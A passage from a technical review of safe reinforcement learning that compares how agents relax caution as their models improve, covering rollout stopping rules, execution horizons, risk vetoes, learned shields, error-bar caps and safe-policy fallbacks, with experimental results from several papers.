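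Frauenknecht and colleagues' agent learns from short simulations, or rollouts, that start from states it has visited. An earlier method by Janner and colleagues made all rollouts longer as training progressed, on the assumption that the model improves everywhere. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead stop each rollout as soon as the disagreement reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they take the level that 95% of rollouts stay below on their first step, average it over training so far and multiply it by an adjustable factor. They also stop every rollout after at most ten steps, because even small errors can accumulate.

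In simulated walking and running tasks, this agent learned substantially faster than the earlier model-based methods, especially with the most complex bodies. It often ended up performing better than an agent that used no model. Setting the threshold too loose led to model exploitation. Setting it too strict also made learning unstable, probably because the rollouts covered too narrow a range of situations.

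#### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Ni and colleagues use nearly the same stopping rule but reach a very different conclusion about how long rollouts should be. Their agent learns only from a fixed dataset. It stops a rollout when the disagreement among 100 models exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement found in the dataset, and it has no ten-step limit. At the loosest setting, a quarter of the rollouts typically ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

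The table gives average scores for four settings of the quantile, from loosest to strictest.

| Benchmark | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Ant in a maze | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Stopping rollouts earlier made the simulations more reliable, but the agent performed much worse because it relied more on its value function, which was far too optimistic. Many other methods control this optimism by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues deliberately left out the penalty, and long rollouts controlled the optimism instead.

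The method set new records on seven of 33 datasets, though the best competing methods still had higher averages on all the benchmarks. The results show that a strict rule of looking less far ahead when the model is uncertain can fail badly if the value function is worse than the model. They don't show that uncertainty should be ignored, since the rollouts still stopped once the disagreement exceeded anything in the data.

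### Planning ahead and acting without looking

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove a version of the opposite rule for language-model agents that break a long task into steps. As the later steps become more uncertain, the best planning horizon gets shorter or stays the same. This uncertainty is about how the task will unfold, not about a learned transition model.

The argument is about wasted effort. Suppose that planning a step costs *c*, and that having a valid plan ready in advance saves an extra *b*. A plan for step *j* is still valid when the agent gets there with probability *p_j*. Planning the step early then pays off if

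$$p_j\ge\frac{c}{c+b}$$

When *b* equals *c*, the agent should plan every step whose plan has at least a 50% chance of surviving. If each further step carries a 10% chance of making the plan obsolete, the agent should plan six steps ahead. At 20% it should plan three, and at 30% only one.

The result assumes that every step takes the same effort to plan and yields the same saving, that planning one step doesn't affect the others, and that a planned step's chance of survival falls with both depth and uncertainty. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. More importantly for safety, the result also assumes that the only penalty for a wrong plan is the effort of making it, whereas a robot that doesn't look far enough ahead may walk off an edge and be damaged.

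A robot may also adapt its execution horizon, which is the number of planned actions it carries out before it observes the world and plans again. This can be shorter than the planning horizon. For example, the replanning agents in the previous section might plan ten steps and execute one. In *When to Plan* (2026), by contrast, the agent either reacts at once or makes a plan of one of several lengths and carries it out in full, so the two horizons are equal. Its choice depends partly on how uncertain its reactive policy is. This kind of uncertainty is a reason to plan more, unlike uncertainty about the model, which is a reason to rely on plans less.

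Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, adapted only the execution horizon. A simulated robot arm generated 16 actions at a time and executed fewer of them when its predictions were uncertain:

$$H_t=\max\big(H_{min},\ \lfloor 16\,e^{-\beta\sigma}\rfloor\big)$$

Here σ is the disagreement among several predictors, and β sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The robot executes nine actions before looking again when βσ is 0.5, and five when βσ is 1.

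The adaptive rule didn't help, because the robot did best when it executed nearly all 16 actions before looking again. It completed 30.5% of its tasks with the adaptive rule and 16.0% when it always executed two actions. Looking again more often made the robot less successful, even though it seems more cautious. These figures come from a single trained system, so they can't rule out a benefit in others. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that another adaptive method, AutoHorizon, consistently beat a rule based on an uncertainty threshold. It also reports that the rule's success depended heavily on where the threshold was set. The cautious agent has no threshold to set, because it always executes one action and then looks again.

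### Why a long veto differs from a long plan

A veto that assumes the worst later actions also searches the model's predictions for an extreme, but it selects the most dangerous sequence instead of the most rewarding one, so it favors errors that overestimate danger rather than reward.

Suppose five actions are available after the next step, each with a true accident risk of 10%, and the agent has tried each one ten times. There is about a 30% chance that at least one of them has caused three or more accidents. The veto would then assign that state a risk of at least 30%, although no action there is that dangerous. The veto overestimates danger for the same reason that a planner overestimates reward.

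The table compares the three kinds of lookahead.

| Lookahead | Mistakes it tends to pick out | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for reward | Reward too high | The agent pursues a gain that isn't there |
| Veto, worst later actions | Danger too high | The agent refuses a safe action |
| Veto, safest later actions | Danger too low | The agent counts on an escape that may fail |

As an earlier section showed, checking more steps ahead with a fixed model never lowers the estimated risk, so a longer veto can only make the agent refuse more actions. If the predictions for those extra steps are bad, the agent loses some progress, whereas a longer plan based on bad predictions can send it somewhere it should never have gone. The two rules are therefore compatible, and in an unfamiliar place an agent could plan for reward over a few steps while still checking for danger over many.

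The asymmetry is weaker for a veto that assumes the safest later actions, because the model may contain escape routes that don't exist in reality. Brorholt and colleagues use pessimistic transition estimates, which reduce this problem.

Refusing an action can also be harmful. If the agent beside the cliff slips, a refusal could block its best way out, and in Pacman, an agent that stands still while a ghost approaches is likely to get caught. When the agent has somewhere safe to wait, extra refusals only slow its progress.

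The asymmetry explains why a long veto is tolerable when the model is poor, but not why the cautious agent should shorten its horizon later. As the model improves, its errors cause fewer false alarms, so a long veto should have fewer drawbacks. The remaining false alarms come from assuming that the agent will make the worst possible choices, and learning the transition probabilities does not correct that assumption.

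### A hazard missing from the model

A veto that looks further ahead can also fail to block an action that it should. Suppose the robot from the walkway example can see the whole walkway and the pit underneath. In its model, the panels always hold and the railings block the sides, so no sequence of actions leads into the pit. The estimated risk is therefore zero however far ahead the robot looks, although the true risk over fifty steps is 64%.

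In the cliff example, by contrast, an agent that wrongly believed it never slipped still kept away from the edge at *H* = 2, because in its model it could still walk off the cliff. A long worst-case veto protects the agent from a hazard missing from its model only if some action in the model leads to the same danger.

The robot could detect the weak panels only if its model allowed for the possibility that they give way. If the model assumed a 1% chance of this at each step, the estimated risk would be about 3% over three steps, 10% over ten and 39% over fifty, so a longer lookahead would make the robot more careful. But the cautious agent would soon lose this protection, because after one safe step across a panel, its counting rule would put the risk of repeating that step at zero. Larger starting counts would preserve some of the doubt. If the robot started with 99 imaginary successes and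 one imaginary failure for each step, it would still estimate a step's risk at 0.67% after fifty safe attempts at it.

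## Relaxing caution without changing the horizon

An agent could attach an error bar to each risk estimate and relax as the error bar shrinks, instead of shortening its horizon as it learns. Mitta and colleagues, including Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, used this approach in a 2023 follow-up paper. Their agent still starts cautious and becomes bolder, but it checks the same number of steps, *m*, throughout training.

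Part of the 2020 estimate comes from assuming the worst later actions, and more data cannot lower that part. An error bar alone would therefore not have been enough, so Mitta and colleagues assume the safest later actions instead.

### An error bar on the risk

The agent again represents its beliefs about each action as a Dirichlet distribution. If α_*j* is its count for next state *j*, including the starting count, and α₀ is the sum of the counts, the agent's estimate of the probability of reaching *j*, and the variance of that estimate, are

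$$\bar p_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_j)=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

Suppose a move has a starting count of 12 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of four slips, one of which leads into a pit. The estimated risk of entering the pit is 1/16, or 6.25%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. After fifty attempts without a slip, the estimate falls to about 1.5% and its standard deviation to about 1.5 percentage points.

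Over several steps, the risk depends on many uncertain probabilities at once. Mitta and colleagues approximate its variance by asking how much the risk would change if each probability changed slightly, and combining these sensitivities with the uncertainty in the probabilities:

$$\bar V=\sum_{(i,b)}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_j}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_j,p_k)$$

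Here *g* is the *m*-step risk as a function of the transition probabilities. The outer sum runs over every state *i* and action *b*, and the inner sum runs over pairs of possible next states.

In the cliff example, staying in cell 2 and then stepping away has a two-step risk of 0.01, the chance of slipping twice. If the agent starts with counts of 9 and 1 for each of the two actions, its estimate is also 0.01, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.013.

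Cantelli's inequality then turns the mean and variance into a limit. For any quantity with mean $\bar\varrho$ and variance *V*, the probability of being at most $\bar\varrho+\lambda$ is at least λ²/(*V* + λ²). Setting this equal to the confidence *C* that the agent requires, and solving for λ, gives

$$\Phi=\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

The agent may take an action only if Φ is no higher than a fixed cap. Suppose the mean risk is 0.05, the standard deviation is also 0.05 and *C* is 0.9. The square root is then 3, so Φ is the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.20. With a standard deviation of 0.01, Φ would be 0.08. Under a cap of 0.1, the agent would refuse the action in the first case and allow it in the second, although the mean risk is the same.

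Three standard deviations is a wide margin, since 1.28 would be enough for 90% confidence if the agent's beliefs followed a bell curve. Some of that margin compensates for the approximate variance, which can be too low when data are scarce. In the two-slip example, the exact standard deviation is 0.015, but the approximation gives 0.013. This lowers Φ from 0.055 to 0.048, so under a 5% cap the agent would allow an action it should refuse.

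Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent keeps trying every action in every state it can reach. As with Q-learning, the proof doesn't cover actions that the veto always blocks.

### What makes the agent relax

The table follows the move with starting counts of 12, 1, 1, 1 and 1, as the agent tries it repeatedly without slipping.

| Safe attempts | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Φ with *C* = 0.9 |
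|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 24% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The agent becomes more willing to take this action because it has tried it. After fifty safe attempts, Φ is close to the 5.8% limit that medical statisticians would calculate.

However, Mitta and colleagues also lower the required confidence, *C*(*n*), towards zero as the number of visits to a state, *n*, increases. They do this because the agent may need to try actions it is unsure about to find the best policy. This brings back a weakness of the shrinking horizon. If the agent has visited a state many times but never tried the move in the table, the mean and standard deviation are still those in the top row. Once *C* has fallen to 0.1, Φ for that move has dropped from 24% to 8.2%, even though the agent has learned nothing about the move.

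The damage is limited because Φ can never fall below the mean risk. Lowering *C* removes only the margin for uncertainty, so the cap still applies to the mean risk over all *m* steps. A shrinking horizon would leave distant accidents out of the estimate altogether.

If no action passes, however, the agent takes the action with the lowest mean risk. It therefore ignores the error bar in exactly the states where it has found nothing safe enough to do.

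### The slippery bridge again

In 2023, Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a bridge, like the one used in 2020 but less slippery. A move succeeded 96% of the time, and each of the four other outcomes had a 1% chance. The agent could see two steps away and checked two steps ahead. They tried three sets of starting counts, with 1, 12 or 96 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of the others. With a count of 1, the agent starts by treating all five outcomes as equally likely, and with a count of 96 it starts with the true probabilities. The results are averages over ten agents.

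| Starting count | Risk cap | Episodes | Crossed the bridge | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 500 | 80.9% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 1,500 | 33.7% | 27.9% |
| 12 | 33% | 500 | 84.9% | 6.4% |
| 12 | 1% | 500 | 76.9% | 0.1% |
| 96 | 1% | 500 | 81.5% | 2.9% |
| 96 | 0.33% | 500 | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| Q-learning | None | 1,500 | 27.6% | 66.0% |

With uninformative starting counts, the stricter cap led to more accidents. The agent initially gives every outcome a 20% chance, so it needs 95 attempts without a particular slip before it estimates that slip's chance at 1%. Near danger, no action passes the cap at first, and the agent can get stuck repeating its fallback action, as the agent described earlier did with "stay". Agents with these settings crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in their first 500 episodes, so Mitta and colleagues extended the runs to 1,500. Even then,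 more than half of the agents failed to find a nearly optimal route.

A more accurate model also led to more accidents. Under the 1% cap, agents with the true probabilities entered unsafe states 14.4 times on average, compared with 0.5 times for agents with a starting count of 12. Mitta and colleagues explain that the less accurate agents estimated the chance of a particular slip at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, so they stayed one cell further from the edge.

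With the true probabilities, moving next to an unsafe cell and then away again has a two-step risk of about 0.96 × 0.01, or just under 1%. The less accurate agent would estimate this risk at 0.75 × 0.0625, or 4.7%. The accurate agent was repeatedly taking a risk that its designers had allowed. Lowering its risk cap to 0.33% reduced accidents to 1.1 per run, and agents with this cap learned faster than any others.

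Since the accurate agent's estimate was close to the cap, even a small error bar would have ruled out the move. The agent probably began walking along the edge only after *C*(*n*) had fallen far. The experiments can't confirm this, because Mitta and colleagues didn't run the method with *C* held constant or without the error bar. They also didn't compare it with the shrinking horizon.

The starting counts mattered again when diagonal moves raised the number of actions from five to nine. With a count of 12 and a cap of 1%, the agents crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes, had 14.5 accidents, and ran out of time in nearly all the rest. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the cap was too low. A count of 12 against eight other outcomes also implies that moves slip 40% of the time, up from 25% with five actions, so the same count was a more pessimistic starting assumption.

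### A shield that learns the odds

Brorholt and colleagues represent uncertainty in each transition probability instead of in the final risk. Their agent is given every possible outcome of each action, but not the probabilities. It counts how often each outcome occurs during training and converts the counts into an interval for each probability. A "robust" shield calculates risk from the least favourable probabilities within these intervals, and an "optimistic" shield from the most favourable. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the cap is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

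Outside the experiment that varied the lookahead, the shield always looks 100 steps ahead with a cap of 5%. It relaxes only because the intervals narrow. Knowing the possible outcomes in advance is a strong assumption, but it removes one weakness of the 2020 agent, because a slip listed among those outcomes keeps a positive probability even if it has never happened.

The type of interval determines how quickly the shield relaxes. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, together contain all the true probabilities with a chosen overall confidence. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, an action needs about 2,000 trials before its estimated probabilities are within 5 percentage points of the true ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that, in some cases, a robust shield with these intervals never became precise enough to be useful.

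Their default intervals narrow faster but have no such guarantee. If the interval for the probability of an accident starts out covering almost all of 0 to 1, then with their settings its upper end is 10/(10 + *n*) after *n* safe trials, which reaches 5% after 190 trials.

A shield that starts out this cautious can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would relax it. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But if the choices are unrestricted and one of five available actions leads off a ledge, an agent beside the ledge will step off it on 1% of its visits, regardless of the shield. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but hardly for a physical robot.

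In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many unsafe episodes during training as the exact shield, which is given the true probabilities. In the gravity task, the final policies were also about equally safe, with 3.9% of episodes unsafe for the learned shield and 4.5% for the exact one. But the agent earned more than twice as much reward with the exact shield (19.86 against 8.27).

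The robust shield was not always safer. In the aircraft task, the agent soon found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along that route. Less familiar routes then looked more dangerous by comparison, so the shield kept the agent on the one it knew. An optimistic shield let the agent look for a better route.

Recomputing the shield is the most expensive part of the method, and doing so more often did not reliably help.

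| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe | Antlion: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% | −2.32 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 12.92 |

Early updates may have made the agent settle on the first route that looked acceptable. The first update also caused a temporary drop in reward in three environments, because the agent had learned its policy under a different set of permitted actions. A sudden change of horizon could cause the same problem.

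Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work could start with an optimistic shield and make it stricter over time. This would reverse the usual practice of loosening the shield, and would accept more danger during training in return for a safer final policy.

### Judging whole policies

Under a veto on single actions, the agent gathers useful data only by chance while it pursues reward. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) has the agent look for such data deliberately. It allows a policy only if the policy's expected cost over an episode stays within budget under every model that fits the data so far. If three such models predict costs of 2, 6 and 11 for a policy and the budget is 10, the agent can't use that policy until its data rule out the third model.

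During an initial phase, the agent picks the permitted policy that will take it where its model is least certain. The new data rule out some models, so more policies are permitted. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. A shrinking horizon relaxes caution wherever the agent happens to go, without directing the agent to where its model is least certain.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no cost during ten episodes of learning. A version that trusted its average model incurred costs but ended up with more reward. The safety proof requires at least one policy known to be safe at the start, and limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change between similar situations. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues also had to let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data before requiring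 it to be safe.

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a safe but conservative policy and lets a less conservative one act as long as the safe policy could still take over. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes control.

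Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 4, and the forecast is 3 plus an allowance of 4 for model uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, so the safe policy takes over. When more data reduce the allowance to 1, the total falls to 8 and the bolder policy can continue. The agent becomes less cautious as its model improves. Unlike the 2020 agent and the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, it also tracks the risk it has already taken.

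In experiments published in January 2026, SOOPER met its safety constraints on every task. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy it started with. The proof requires that safe policy to stay within budget under every model that is plausible at the start. It also requires the policy's expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best permitted policy, so a designer who can meet both requirements has already solved much of the safety problem.

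### Varying the pessimism from action to action

In large environments, the agent can't count its visits to every state, so it may train a neural network to predict future cost. Designers often bias these predictions upwards to be safe, but if every action looks costly, the agent can't easily tell a mild risk from a serious one. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) apply most of the bias where the network is uncertain, and double its weight where the predicted cost is above average. As the network becomes more certain about an action, the bias for that action shrinks. Because the network generalises, experience in one place can also reduce its uncertainty in similar places, which doesn't happen with visit counts.

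The safety benefit is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations, but this figure seems to come from one task and a comparison with an agent that had no safety constraint. In that task, the new method reduced the average cost from 9.50 to 6.01. An ordinary cost-predicting network and one with a uniform bias had lower costs, at 5.96 and 5.57, but they earned rewards of only 5.12 and 5.48, compared with 6.38 for the new method. Bethell and colleagues therefore show that selective pessimism can preserve reward at a similar level of safety. They do not prove that the agent stays safe, and measuring the network's uncertainty requires extra gradient calculations.

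Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, vary how optimistic the agent is about its own ignorance. The agent draws many possible sets of transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and calculates the expected future value of an action under each. It then ranks the results and uses the one at a chosen quantile. A quantile of 0.2 is pessimistic, because the agent believes there is an 80% chance that the true value is higher. The quantile for each action rises over time:

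$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\delta\,r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\ \underline\alpha\Big\}$$

Here *k* counts the times the agent has updated its policy, and *r_k* is the number of visits to the state-action pair divided by the average for all pairs. δ sets the sensitivity, and $\underline\alpha$ is the lowest quantile allowed. With δ = 1 and $\underline\alpha$ = 0.2, a pair with an average number of visits has a quantile of 0.2 at the tenth update, 0.47 at the hundredth and 0.76 at the thousandth. A pair with a tenth as many visits has a quantile of 0.91 at the tenth update.

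The agent is therefore most optimistic about the actions it has tried least, which helps it find rewards but is dangerous beside a cliff. Song and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from safe exploration. They want to protect the agent from decisions based on poor estimates, not from dangers in the environment, and their method cannot veto actions.

They tested it on a version of FrozenLake with a shortcut that usually led into a hole the agent could rarely leave. The adaptive agent lost less reward than one that drew a single model from its beliefs and acted as if it were true. In another task, with the main reward at the far end of a chain of ten states, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 stayed near the start, while the adaptive agent went further. This supports Mitta and colleagues' argument that an agent has to relax some of its caution to keep learning. The drawback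 is the computation required, since the agent has to sample its beliefs and solve the whole model again at every update, which is about once every ten steps with γ = 0.9.

### The price of a fixed horizon

As its horizon shrank, the 2020 agent eventually entered the corridor with a drop on the fourth step. With *m* = 4 and a correct model, Mitta and colleagues' agent would estimate the risk of entering as 1 and stay out, however low *C*(*n*) became. Brorholt and colleagues' shield would also block the corridor on every visit, although the robot would still enter on the occasional random step. The policy-based methods would include the robot's fall in their cost forecasts.

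A fixed horizon still has to be long enough. If the robot's sensors reached only three cells, Mitta and colleagues would have to set *m* to 3 or less, and their agent would fail to detect the drop no matter how much it learned.

Shrinking the horizon takes much less computation. The 2020 agent calculates less in a familiar state than in a new one because it works back through fewer steps. Mitta and colleagues' agent checks all *m* steps every time and also calculates the variance. For a single action with five possible outcomes, the variance formula has 25 terms.

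The alternatives also depend more on what the designer supplies, whether that is starting counts, a list of possible outcomes or a safe policy. In the bridge experiment with five actions, changing one starting count from 1 to 12, with the cap unchanged, cut the share of episodes with an accident from 27.9% to 0.1%. The 2020 agent's initial model matters less, because one attempt at an action overrides it.
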